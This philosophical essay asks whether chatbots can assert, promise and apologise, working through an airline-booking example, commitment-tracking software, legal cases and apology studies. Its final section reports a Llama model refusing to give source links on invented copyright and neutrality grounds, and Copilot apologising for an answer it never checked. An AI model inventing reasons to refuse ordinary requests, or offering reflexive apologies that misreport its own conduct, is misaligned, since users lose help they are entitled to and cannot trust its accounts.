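The American philosopher David Lewis compared conversation to baseball in a 1979 paper, *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. A baseball game has a score at every point, which determines what counts as correct play. A conversation also has a score, which includes what the speakers take for granted and what is permissible, but it adjusts more easily. If the customer says "my daughter's ticket has the same mistake", the score now includes that she has a daughter, although she never asserted it and nobody agreed to it. Lewis used the term "accommodation" for the way the score changes, within limits, so that what someone has just said counts as correct play.

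Robert Brandom made scorekeeping the basis of a theory of meaning in *Making It Explicit* (1994). As an inferentialist, he explains a sentence's meaning by what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out. Understanding "the booking is non-refundable" involves knowing that it rules out getting the fare back. His scorekeepers track what each speaker is committed to and which of those commitments she is entitled to, since she may be committed to a claim without good support for it. An assertion also licenses hearers to repeat it and to refer challenges back to the original speaker. If the customer's husband asks how she knows about Friday, she can answer that the airline told her.

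Each participant keeps a score for everyone, herself included. These scores may differ, and none is official. An airline manager who knows that the deadline has moved will treat the assistant as committed to "Friday" but no longer entitled to it, while the customer still treats it as both committed and entitled. Walton points out that Brandom exempts some claims, such as "I have ten fingers", from the general duty to defend a claim on demand.

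*Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* objects to an earlier version of this account, which Brandom published in 1983. The paper argues that asserting something commits the speaker to its truth, and explains this commitment as an obligation to ensure that the claim is true. Brandom appealed instead to a duty to justify the claim if challenged. The airline's assistant would have different duties under the two accounts. If it only had to answer challenges, it could wait to check the policy until the customer asked about Friday. If it had to ensure that its claim was true, it would have a reason to check before speaking, and a wrong deadline would put its statement at fault even if nobody ever asked. Functional responsibility as defined here does not require choosing between the accounts, but a system built only to answer challenges would leave many customers misinformed.

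### Why a norm is not a regularity

These philosophers deny that correctness is a matter of what speakers regularly do. The argument comes from Wittgenstein, by way of Saul Kripke's 1982 book about him, and Brandom uses it in *Making It Explicit*. Suppose the airline's log shows that the assistant promised ten name corrections and made all ten, and that every surname happened to have fewer than twelve letters. The log fits the pattern of making every promised correction, but it also fits the pattern of making every promised correction to a surname of fewer than twelve letters. The assistant then promises to correct a booking for a Ms Featherstonehaugh and doesn't. This is a mistake if the pattern was to keep every promise, but if the pattern covered only the shorter names, the assistant has carried on as before.

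A log of kept and broken promises, however long, cannot by itself determine which later act is a mistake. The next ten promises could be kept or broken in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, each of which continues the log in line with some pattern. Counting the most common behaviour as correct doesn't solve the problem. If a fault made the assistant break nine promises in ten, keeping a promise would then count as a mistake.

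Writing the rule down does not solve this, because people can apply a written rule in different ways. They might disagree, for example, about whether "keep your promises" covers a promise made on the basis of a deadline that has since changed. A second rule for interpreting the first would raise the same problem. Brandom concludes that explicit rules depend on norms implicit in practice, in the way participants treat one another's moves as correct or incorrect.

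Treating something as a mistake is also behaviour, though, so the same problem may arise again. If "mistake" just meant "what people object to", nobody could object wrongly, but people clearly do. Brandom accepts this and holds that objections can themselves be correct or incorrect. On his view, norms do not reduce to regularities of behaviour at any level, so correctness cannot be defined in non-normative terms. An engineer building the assistant still needs a working standard, and will usually use whatever the airline and its customers agree to treat as a broken promise.

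Wilfrid Sellars, on whom Brandom draws heavily, described "pattern-governed behaviour", which lies between merely fitting a pattern and obeying a rule. Dropped chalk merely fits a pattern when it falls, while a person obeys a rule when she grasps what it requires and acts for that reason. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* illustrates pattern-governed behaviour with a passage from 1974. Such behaviour shows a pattern because selective reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it, and the speaker need not intend the pattern. Small children learn much of their language this way, from adults who grasp the rules.

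Sellars paired this with a distinction between what someone ought to do and how something ought to be. A clock can't obey a rule, but it ought to strike on the hour, and if it doesn't, the clockmaker ought to mend it. The clock's behaviour is open to criticism even though the clock has no duties. Similarly, much of what a child says is correct or incorrect before the child can follow rules of action.

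Post-training closely resembles this. If developers give higher scores to replies that honour earlier promises, the model's promise-keeping is pattern-governed in Sellars's sense, because the pattern exists as a result of trainers applying a standard. This sets the model well apart from the chalk. But Sellars also thought that a mature speaker has to grasp rules of action for herself, and reinforcement alone doesn't show that anyone has reached that stage. His account is of limited help in deciding when a model has reached it because, as Gauker (2025) objects, Sellars never clearly explains the nature of the rule-governed moves that are supposed to give words their meaning.

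### Whether the argument also defeats a functional account

Functional responsibility depends on how a system works, so inspecting the system can answer part of the argument. An engineer who can inspect the assistant doesn't have to guess from ten log entries. She may find that the correction tool cuts off every surname after eight letters, and she can then predict what it would do with any name, including that it will change the booking to "Lindqvis". But she can't tell from the code whether the cut-off is a fault or a deliberate limit imposed by an old boarding-pass printer. For that she has to know what the tool is for and what the airline has promised its customers.

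The argument therefore defeats any account on which a system's own workings determine what it ought to do. The working definition of functional responsibility avoids this objection if the standard comes from outside the system. People establish what a promise requires, and the system is functionally responsible if its record of the promise makes it act accordingly. Chess programs work like this. The rule against castling out of check belongs to a game people invented, so nobody could discover from the electronics alone why the move is wrong. But the program tracks whether its king is in check, and the result changes which moves it will make.

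An external standard also provides a way to tell standing by a claim from merely being affected by it, which the definition lacked. The effect has to be one that the rules of the conversation call for. If the assistant becomes more apologetic after making a promise but no more likely to edit the booking, the promise has affected its behaviour without leading it to keep the promise. If it cites the fare conditions when challenged, or tells the customer that the deadline has changed, the effect is of the right kind.

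On this view, functional responsibility is not a purely mechanical property, because someone has to decide what counts as keeping, defending or withdrawing a commitment, and people may disagree. Suppose an airline's system tells a customer "I'll fix that for you". If the airline thinks this means "I'll pass it on" and the customer thinks it means that the booking will change, they will judge the system differently. Anyone who writes a program to track commitments has to settle such questions in advance.

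### Commitments and obligations in software

The computer scientist Munindar Singh developed a formal treatment in the 1990s for programs that deal with one another, for instance when one orders goods and another supplies them. In a common version, a commitment is a relation with four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, action)

The debtor owes the creditor the action if the condition comes true. The assistant's promise might be written C(assistant, customer, she confirms the spelling, the booking reads "Lindqvist"). Once she confirms the spelling, the assistant owes her the correction unconditionally.

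Six operations change such a record. Making the promise creates the commitment, and correcting the booking discharges it. The assistant, as debtor, can cancel the commitment, which may leave it open to a complaint. The customer, as creditor, can release the assistant, and then has no grounds for complaint. The assistant can also delegate the job to a new debtor, such as an employee on the evening shift, and the customer can assign her claim to a new creditor, such as a travel agent who takes over her trip. Cancelling and releasing both remove the commitment from the list, so a program that stored only the list would treat them alike. They differ in standing, which is a person's authority to end a particular commitment. A well-designed program would check who is asking before it deleted anything, so that another passenger in a shared chat could not release the assistant from its promise to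 Ms Lindqvist.

Singh's relation describes what one party owes another but doesn't make a program act on it. Traum and Allen (1994), in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, built a system in which obligations drive behaviour. Most computer models of dialogue then assumed that a hearer answers a question because she recognises that the speaker wants to know something and adopts the goal of telling him. Traum and Allen objected that people answer even when they have no such goal. People usually reply to a stranger who asks for the time, and a politician at a press conference has to say something even if he wants to keep the answer secret.

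They proposed that a question obliges the hearer to respond, whether or not the hearer wants to. Similarly, under their other rules, someone who promises an action, or accepts a request for one, is obliged to carry it out. Someone who receives a request is obliged to accept or reject it, and an utterance that the hearer has not understood creates an obligation to repair it.

Traum and Allen also deny that obligations are just expectations. A speaker who does something unexpected has often done nothing wrong, but others can hold her accountable if she violates an obligation. Programs in their model can also violate an obligation when it conflicts with a goal. This matters because if a program could not break its promises, there would be no difference between what it does and what it ought to do.

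The system was part of TRAINS, an assistant for planning rail freight. In the example dialogue, a user wants to ship a boxcar of oranges to Bath by 8 a.m., and the system agrees. The system keeps a stack of pending conversational obligations for each participant and deals with the most recent first. At each step, it updates its beliefs and checks for outstanding obligations. It carries out its existing intentions only if no obligations are outstanding, and turns to its wider goals only after that.

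When the system forms an intention to meet an obligation, it takes the obligation off the stack before meeting it. If it later drops the intention without acting and the obligation still holds, it puts the obligation back. The airline's assistant needs a similar safeguard, because a record that treated the promise of a correction as the correction itself would show nothing left to do. Traum and Allen's program also depends on recognising that someone has made a promise. If it misses one, no obligation arises.

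### The booking, turn by turn

The table covers the exchange between the customer and the assistant from Tuesday to Wednesday. In it, *s* is the claim that her surname is Lindqvist, *f* is the claim that corrections are free until Friday, *t* is the claim that they are free until Thursday, and *p* is the assistant's promise to correct her booking without charge. On Wednesday morning, between turns 3 and 4, the airline moves the deadline to Thursday.

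| Turn | Move | Customer's commitments | Assistant's commitments | Entitlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer states *s* | *s* | None | Assistant may rely on *s* on her word |
| 2 | Assistant accepts *s*, states *f* and promises *p* | *s* | *s*, *f*, *p* | Customer may rely on *f* and demand *p* |
| 3 | Customer thanks the assistant and closes the chat | *s*, *f* | *s*, *f*, *p* | Customer may repeat *f* and refer doubters to the assistant |
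| 4 | Customer returns, drops *f* and asks the assistant why it holds *f* | *s* | *s*, *f*, *p* | Assistant must support *f* or give it up |
| 5 | Assistant reads the new policy, retracts *f* and states *t* | *s* | *s*, *t*, *p* | Customer may no longer rely on *f* but may still demand *p* |
| 6 | Customer accepts *t*, says that her plans have changed and releases the assistant from *p* | *s*, *t* | *s*, *t* | Customer may no longer demand *p* |

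The customer becomes committed to *f* at turn 3 without saying anything about it, because she goes on as if it were settled. She drops it at turn 4, in line with a rule that Hamblin considered but did not require, under which a player may ask "why?" only about a statement that the other player is committed to and she is not. The policy change on Wednesday morning doesn't alter anyone's commitments, because nobody has said anything, but it removes the support for *f*. From then until turn 5, the assistant is committed to a claim it is no longer entitled to make.

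At turn 5 the assistant can withdraw *f* on its own, because a speaker may take back her own claim, but it cannot release itself from *p*. If it announced that it would not make the correction, that would be a cancellation in Singh's terms, and the customer would have a grievance. The promise therefore survives when the assistant retracts the deadline that accompanied it. An assistant that merely read the new policy aloud would also arrive at *t*, but the customer would be left with two conflicting deadlines and would not know whether she could still get the free correction.

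The release in turn 6 tests whether the assistant also keeps track of when a commitment ends. Correcting the booking after the release would not break the promise, but the promise would no longer be a reason to do it. The edit might even cause trouble if the customer had already sold her ticket back. A system guided by its commitments should stop when they end, whereas one that had simply learned to complete name corrections would probably continue.

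### Being scored, keeping score and being guided

An onlooker could fill in the table from a transcript, even if the assistant had never read the table. The onlooker could do the same for a printed notice, crediting it with *f* on Tuesday and complaining on Wednesday when somebody replaced it. So being responsible can't just mean having a score, because the notice would then be responsible for its deadline.

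A speaker is scored when someone assigns commitments to her, keeps score when she records her own or other people's commitments, and is guided by the score when it changes what she does. Jurors score a witness who may never speak to them. A stenographer keeps a complete record of what the witness said without being bound by any of it. A forgetful man who does what is on the list his wife has given him is guided by a record he does not keep. Functional responsibility requires a record that guides what the speaker does, so being scored and keeping score are not enough for it, even together.

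Keeping track of commitments takes skill, and it is harder when speakers have something to hide. In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) asked people and language models to judge how answers under cross-examination helped or harmed the side giving them. They used transcripts from three American trials, including O.J. Simpson's, and treated each answer as taking on or avoiding commitments before a jury. In one example, a lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she falsified an incident report, and she replies that a colleague once corrected one. GPT-4o judged that this damaged her position, but the answer helped her because it suggested a denial without quite committing her to one.

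Among the models tested, larger ones agreed more closely with human judgements, but those with extra reasoning often did worse, partly because they handled self-contradiction badly. These models were poor at tracking what hostile witnesses had committed themselves to. The findings are weaker evidence of how well an assistant tracks its own promises to a cooperative customer, where less is left implicit.

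*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a debating platform that keeps commitment stores for both human and model debaters. A language model classifies each sentence as a type of move, such as a claim, a challenge or a retraction, and the program updates the stores by fixed rules. It adds claims and removes those that are retracted, and a debater who concedes the opponent's opening claim or withdraws her own loses. In the simplest setup, the model debater receives the debate history and the claims and commitments so far, which can guide its next turn.

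Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates on British politics between 13 students and nine versions of three models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Crowdworkers who read excerpts ranked all nine versions above every human for persuasiveness. Under the formal rules, the models did substantially worse, and the humans were competitive with them. Sounding convincing and managing one's commitments are evidently different abilities, at least in these models, which are now a generation or more old.

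But we can't tell from the debates how much the stores guided the debaters. All nine versions worked with stores, so there is no comparison with debaters who had none, and the models could also have kept track of their commitments by rereading the transcript. The platform's method of picking winners is also a poor guide to responsibility. A debater who withdraws her main claim because her opponent has refuted it loses the debate, even though responsibility for the claim may require her to withdraw it.

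The onlooker objection therefore succeeds against a view on which having a score is enough, but not against one that also requires the speaker's conduct to depend on the score. One can test for this dependence by deleting *p* from the assistant's memory. If the assistant still makes the correction, its record of *p* did not cause the correction.

### Whether language models are players

Inferentialism was not intended as a theory of machines, and it can be used to argue either that machines can make claims or that they can't. Brandom contrasts people who make claims with a parrot that has learned to squawk "that's red" at red things. The parrot responds reliably but isn't making a claim, because it doesn't treat "red" as ruling out "green" or implying "coloured". Language models are harder to exclude, because their output follows inferential links across a wide range of subjects and changes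 when a user challenges it.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, draws on this to argue for partial admission. Language coordinates what people do, and Leighton identifies three capacities that make this possible: taking up what others say, repairing misunderstandings and correcting errors. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, is told about the Eiffel Tower, and explains that she meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan city. Leighton concludes that language models are "norm-sensitive", meaning that they track and adjust to the norms of conversation, and that we can see this without a theory of consciousness or intention.

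Hamblin's approach gives further support, since his rules never mention inner states. If the assistant makes legal moves, answers challenges and withdraws what it can't defend, the rules give no reason to treat it differently from a human player. The penalties in these games are often just changes in score, which weakens the objection that a player must have something to lose. In Walton's game CB+, for example, a player who disowns a statement that follows from her own commitments risks losing her points. An airline could similarly penalise its assistant by blocking it from quoting deadlines after it had given two wrong ones. The assistant would then lose an entitlement, though it would not suffer.

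The argument against admitting models as full players is that players do more than respond to norms. For Brandom, a player keeps track of others' commitments and acknowledges her own, and Leighton denies that models acknowledge commitments of their own. A "norm-responsible" speaker recognises that she is bound by what she has said, can see that she was wrong, understands her reasons as a defence of her claim, and bears the consequences. Leighton thinks none of this is true of models. He calls their outputs "commitment-apt", meaning that they can function as commitments in a conversation, but attributes those commitments to the developers, deployers and users.

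Leighton's evidence is that a model will admit an error and then repeat it in a new conversation. It may also reason its way to one answer to a dilemma and, after a restart, to the opposite answer, without noticing the conflict. This would count heavily against a person, but a restart removes the earlier conversation from the model's input, so a fair test would leave that record in place. Leighton anticipates this objection and replies that "retrieval is not ownership". On this view, a model with a memory may read its old statement and repeat or contradict it, depending on what the context makes likely, without any pressure to reconcile its new answer with the old one.

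That reply mixes a claim about self-awareness with one about behaviour. Leighton calls the missing element a reflexive, self-conscious relation to one's own words, and says that better training will not supply it because the difference between a tool and an agent is conceptual. But Leighton also describes the gap as one in "commitment-keeping architecture", which engineers can change, and limits the analysis to current systems. Leighton counts a model's written reasoning as owned when the system identifies it as its own, lets it constrain what it does later, and takes responsibility for conflicts by defending, revising or retracting. Apart from the word "responsibility", these conditions are close to the definition of functional responsibility.

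Experiments on promises could partly settle whether models meet these conditions when they have a record. Suppose the assistant finds Tuesday's promise in its notes, reads Wednesday's policy, and tells the customer without prompting that the two conflict and that it will honour the promise. It would then have identified its earlier words, let them constrain its conduct and dealt with the conflict. Leighton could still deny that the assistant was aware of itself as the one who promised, but a commitment store does not record that kind of awareness.

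## The view that people answer for what the system says

Leighton attributes a model's commitments to the people who develop, deploy and use it. Other philosophers have built on this idea with the proxy view, which holds that when a chatbot speaks, the people or company behind it are speaking, or at least answer for its words. The promise to the customer would then come from the airline, and the assistant would only have delivered it. A company could answer for a chatbot's words without being the speaker, just as an employer can answer for a crash without having driven the van. Courts usually need to decide only whether the company answers for the words, while philosophers also dispute whether it is the speaker.

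### Speaking on someone else's behalf

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, defended the proxy view when most talking programs simply turned data into sentences. Google Maps, for example, could direct a driver from Amsterdam to Irkutsk with a set of instructions that perhaps nobody had ever considered before. Nickel therefore counted the program as an author of the content. But a message also has force, which determines whether it is a promise, a question or a threat. He proposed tracing the force to whoever deploys the program, because a machine can't vouch for its own reliability or take responsibility for being right, even if a driver can learn the route from it.

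Nickel compares the machine to an eight-year-old, Lisa, whose father, Bart, sends her to buy whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to make sense to the shopkeeper, but anyone who wants to know why she bought that flour should ask Bart. This answers the objection that the airline never chose the assistant's words, because Bart is still the one to explain the purchase even though he didn't choose Lisa's words.

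Nickel thinks responsibility for a machine may lie with nobody until law or convention assigns it, and he expected some companies to take advantage of this. In his example, a ticketing system overlooks a recent price rise, and the company then claims that the sales aren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions.

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, describe more exactly what a proxy does. A spokeswoman who announces that the city council approves money for a bus station isn't approving anything herself, and may even have voted against it. She performs the act for the council, which doesn't show that she has performed, or could perform, one for herself. Green and Michel also require less of a speaker's mind than most theories do, replacing intentions with objectives, which a system without consciousness could have. A machine might have the objective of putting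 a marble in a bowl if it represents the marble as something to be put there, can tell marbles from dice, and can infer that a marble in the bowl is not in the cup. A proxy could therefore have capabilities of its own, and the account is consistent with the airline's assistant keeping and using a record of its promises.

Another argument, made by Butlin and Viebahn (2025) in *AI assertion*, is that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that a sanction in this argument requires that hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for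 the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the need for all three with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds, but nobody would say they had punished it, because nothing is good or bad for a thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn think that having interests would probably require a system to be conscious or to care about something, and they see little reason to believe that current chatbots meet either condition. An assistant that the airline has barred from quoting deadlines after two mistakes is in the same position as the thermometer, but the airline does have interests, because it can lose customers and lawsuits.

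This shows that the airline is a fitting target for sanctions, but not that it made the assertion. A dog's owner can be liable when the dog bites a postman, even though the owner didn't bite him. To show that the airline made the assertion, the proxy theorist has to add that the airline authorised the assistant to speak for it, as the council authorised its spokeswoman. Airlines that put an assistant on their own website to answer customers have plausibly done so. It is not obvious that developers of general-purpose chatbots have authorised them to speak for anyone.

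### Treating the chatbot as a character

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, needs no such authorisation, because he argues that the outputs of current chatbots are literally meaningless. He points out that most theories of meaning require something chatbots lack, whether that is the right causal or social links between words and things, an intention to communicate, or following a convention that the speaker could have broken. Yet people plainly learn from chatbots, as when someone asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou".

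Mallory's solution is that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. He takes the idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton (not the Douglas Walton of the dialogue games). Children who pretend that the carpet is lava are interested in the imagined lava itself, but people also use pretence to convey facts, as when someone explains that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. Mallory thinks the pretence involved in using chatbots is of this second kind. He applies the idea to ELIZA, a 1960s program that parodied a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded, but Mallory thinks she may have been playing make-believe.

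Fictionalism works well for the Friday deadline. The customer can imagine a clerk who tells her "Friday", and use the pretence to find out when corrections really stop being free. The promise is more difficult, because the clerk who owes her a correction is fictional, while she wants the real booking changed and can't complain to a character. If somebody really owes her the correction, the explanation has to come from another view, such as the proxy view. The pretence is still compatible with functional responsibility, because whether a stored promise makes the program edit the booking doesn't depend on what the customer imagines.

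### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne reject both accounts. They object that fictionalism treats a chatbot as merely a better prop than a calculator, when it seems closer to a human speaker in substance as well as appearance. Against the proxy view, they argue that ordinary conversations with general-purpose chatbots have no obvious principal, meaning someone on whose behalf the chatbot speaks. They think the view has a problem even where there is a principal. If the chatbot only relays the principal's words, like someone reading out a script, the view leaves out everything that distinguishes the chatbot from a talking clock. If it has some freedom in speaking for the principal, it makes its own assertions about what the principal thinks, which requires the abilities that the proxy view was supposed to do without.

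Lisa's case suggests a solution. She has more freedom than someone reading a script, but Bart can rely on her even if she lacks an adult's understanding of buying and selling. Williams and Bayne would probably agree about Lisa, because they think the ability to assert comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is only partway to asserting that she went to the zoo. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do something similar, though with different strengths and weaknesses.

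Their evidence is partly behavioural. Chatbots defend, explain and retract claims, and switch between stating facts and telling stories. Williams and Bayne also cite evidence from inside the models. In a 2024 study, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne call such states "somewhat belief-like". They reply to Butlin and Viebahn that the thermometer has none of these features, which is why it seems absurd to credit it with even a rudimentary assertion.

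Green and Michel deny that anything can be partly a speech act. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an ability can come in degrees even when the resulting obligation does not. A four-year-old may have a shaky grasp of promising, and an assistant a shakier one, but the customer is either owed a free correction or she isn't. Proto-assertion describes what the assistant can do, so it doesn't settle who owes the correction.

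### Löhr's responsibility gap

Löhr's 2025 preprint *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that sometimes nobody answers for what the system says. It builds on a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, which introduced the idea of a responsibility gap, a case in which someone should answer for an outcome but nobody meets the conditions for doing so. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost to his company. Matthias thinks the manufacturer can't justly be held responsible for this behaviour, because it could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned.

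Löhr thinks chatbots create a different kind of gap. If a driver runs someone over, strangers as well as the victim can demand that he answer for it. But someone who promises to mow a neighbour's lawn owes it to that neighbour, and only the neighbour has a personal complaint if the promise is broken. Assertions are similar, since a person who says the bank opens on Sundays owes it to her hearer to be right and to have a reason for saying so. Löhr calls such obligations "directed". When a chatbot makes a promise or a false statement, the user looks for the party who owes her something. The chatbot seems incapable of having such an obligation, and Löhr argues that the company often doesn't have one either.

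Löhr's examples involve an imaginary assistant, Alexa 2.0, which Amazon sells with a warning that it will need about a year to learn its owner's habits. He accepts the proxy view for purchases. If the owner orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her the apology. But suppose she tells Alexa to turn the oven on at exactly 6 p.m. and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and remind her that the device is still learning. Or suppose Alexa promises to buy a new product when it comes out and then doesn't. The owner asks Amazon why, but Amazon can't tell her, because it can check whether the program works but not how the program arrived at this failure. Löhr concludes that she has a complaint about a broken promise but no one she can properly address it to.

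A proxy theorist can agree that the obligation is directed and still assign it to the company. When a human clerk promises Ms Lindqvist a correction, the airline owes it to her and not to the next passenger, although no director has ever heard of her. The promise binds the airline if it falls within the clerk's job, because the airline put the clerk at the desk to make promises of that kind. The airline doesn't have to foresee the promise or have access to the clerk's reasons, which may be as obscure as Alexa's.

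The oven example supports Löhr better, because Amazon did not really sell the device to speak for the company about dinner. But a proxy theorist can say that the buyer either accepted the risk of mistakes, in which case the cold food is bad luck, or did not get a fair warning, in which case Amazon answers for failing to give one. Critics of Matthias have made a similar point about the lift. Löhr replies that the cold food cannot be called bad luck, because calling Alexa's words a promise already implies that someone owes something.

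Löhr also relies heavily on the device continuing to learn after the sale. In an ordinary deployment today, the system stores what it has "learned" about a customer in a memory that the company designed. The company can't predict every reply, but it decides what the memory stores and when the program reads it, so it has more control than the maker of the lift had.

The objection is most persuasive when nobody has given the chatbot the job of speaking for them. If a general-purpose chatbot tells a traveller that an airline's corrections are free until Friday, the airline hasn't authorised the statement and the developer has only offered a tool that is often right, so there may be nobody who owes the traveller a correct answer.

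Löhr thinks that in such cases we must either deny that chatbots really speak or widen the concept of responsibility to include them. He prefers to widen it, because he believes that without words such as "promise" and "assertion" people would have no language for what chatbots do. But one can report that the program displayed the sentence "I'll correct your booking" and that no correction followed. One can also use Mallory's notion of pretence or Williams and Bayne's notion of proto-assertion. Löhr concedes in a footnote that promises may be intelligible in non-normative terms and that obligations may not be essential to them. Denying that chatbots speak therefore creates fewer problems than he suggests. The customer would still have a complaint, since she relied on the sentence, but she could complain about a misleading website on the same grounds.

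The problem with widening the concept is that Löhr doesn't say what it would then require of a chatbot. Functional responsibility is one possible answer. If the owner tells Alexa about the cold food, Alexa can record the complaint and turn the oven on at six the next day. But it has no money to replace the dinner, and on Butlin and Viebahn's account it wouldn't suffer if it failed again. On this reading, the wider concept would cover correcting and explaining mistakes but leave compensation to people.

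*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* would also widen responsibility, for practical reasons. It starts from the principle that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another, yet it makes the owner of an AI agent ultimately responsible for it. It would extend responsibility to the agent itself where tracing a decision to people becomes impractical. In its scenario, society would treat such systems first as artefacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals. This is a theorist's proposal, and it conflicts with existing law, which has long allowed one person to make binding promises for another.

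### What courts and statutes do

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. It told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The same answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow passengers to claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt flew and then applied, but the airline refused. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

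Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of it against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

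The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It didn't find that Air Canada had promised him a refund, and it didn't have to decide who was speaking. The decision supports the claim that companies answer for their chatbots, but not the claim that they speak through them. As a small-claims decision, it doesn't bind other courts. But it undercuts Löhr's inference from unpredictability, because the tribunal asked whether the airline had been careful, not whether it could have foreseen this particular sentence.

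California has since addressed the separate-entity argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, point to the fault of other people, or argue, as Matthias's lift manufacturer might, that the harm wasn't foreseeable. Utah has had a narrower rule since 2024, under which a business accused of breaking certain consumer-protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement.

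The principle is older for contracts. Under the federal E-Sign Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. This is close to Nickel's position, including his point that the action has to be attributed by law.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. Löhr treats this ability as a reason not to hold the company responsible, but under the directive it can count against the company. The directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it wouldn't help a passenger who had only paid too much for a ticket.

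These rules remove an excuse but don't guarantee that anyone will be liable. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered ChatGPT's false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. A journalist received the statement while researching a lawsuit and soon established that it was untrue. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reader who had seen the company's warnings about errors would not have taken the output as fact, and partly because Walters had shown neither negligence nor recoverable damages. Löhr could see a gap here, but the court's reasoning implies that there was no legal wrong to answer for.

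A court can also assess a company's conduct without a theory of who produced a chatbot's words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let claims about the app's design go ahead but declined, at that stage, to hold that its output was speech in the constitutional sense. That constitutional question differs from the philosophers' question of whether chatbots speak.

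### What a chatbot's apology accomplishes

Apologies are a hard case for the proxy view, because an apology usually has to come from whoever did the wrong. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, like a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold. They contrast these with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, which has twelve features. These include admitting the facts, accepting responsibility, feeling regret and committing to not repeating the wrong. Smith treats the list as an ideal, and most human apologies fall short of it too.

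Magnus and colleagues go further and deny that chatbots can genuinely apologise. They argue that an apology needs a first-person attitude, which a model doesn't acquire just by learning to write "I" from other people's sentences. An apology also requires a moral agent who can decide to change. They conclude that Mallory's pretence mostly doesn't help, because although users can learn about the world by pretending that a chatbot asserts something, pretending that it is sorry only adds to the fantasy about the chatbot.

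In one example published by Magnus and colleagues, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot in October 2024 by saying that a wrong answer from a few days earlier had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry", offered to look into it, and asked what the topic had been. It was apologising for an answer that it couldn't identify and hadn't checked. Magnus and colleagues observe that chatbots tend to apologise whenever someone complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. The user therefore can't tell from such an apology whether the system was wrong, so the apology is not a sign of functional responsibility.

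A Llama model did better in November 2024. It had refused to give a user links to its sources, citing copyright and neutrality. When the user objected that these excuses made no sense, it replied that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy and shouldn't have made those claims. This reply withdrew specific statements that were still in the conversation, as a record of commitments should allow, so the user could stop relying on them even if nobody was sorry. Google's Gemini, asked why it had assumed that a surgeon in a story was a man, blamed "a subconscious bias on my part" and offered to try again. The offer was useful, but the diagnosis was probably a stock phrase that people use in such situations.

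The make-believe argument is therefore stronger for remorse than for correction. Magnus and colleagues accept that future chatbots might apologise only when they had made a mistake, or credibly signal that they would avoid similar mistakes, and that users would learn something about the world from such outputs. But they think that even then the system would not experience remorse or take responsibility.

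An apology can also leave a loss uncompensated. Copilot's sympathetic reply didn't return the $130, and the Air Canada employee's admission didn't get Moffatt his money. If the airline's assistant has given Ms Lindqvist a wrong deadline, it can withdraw the claim and correct the booking, but only the airline can refund a fee, and only people there can regret having misled her.

### Room for both

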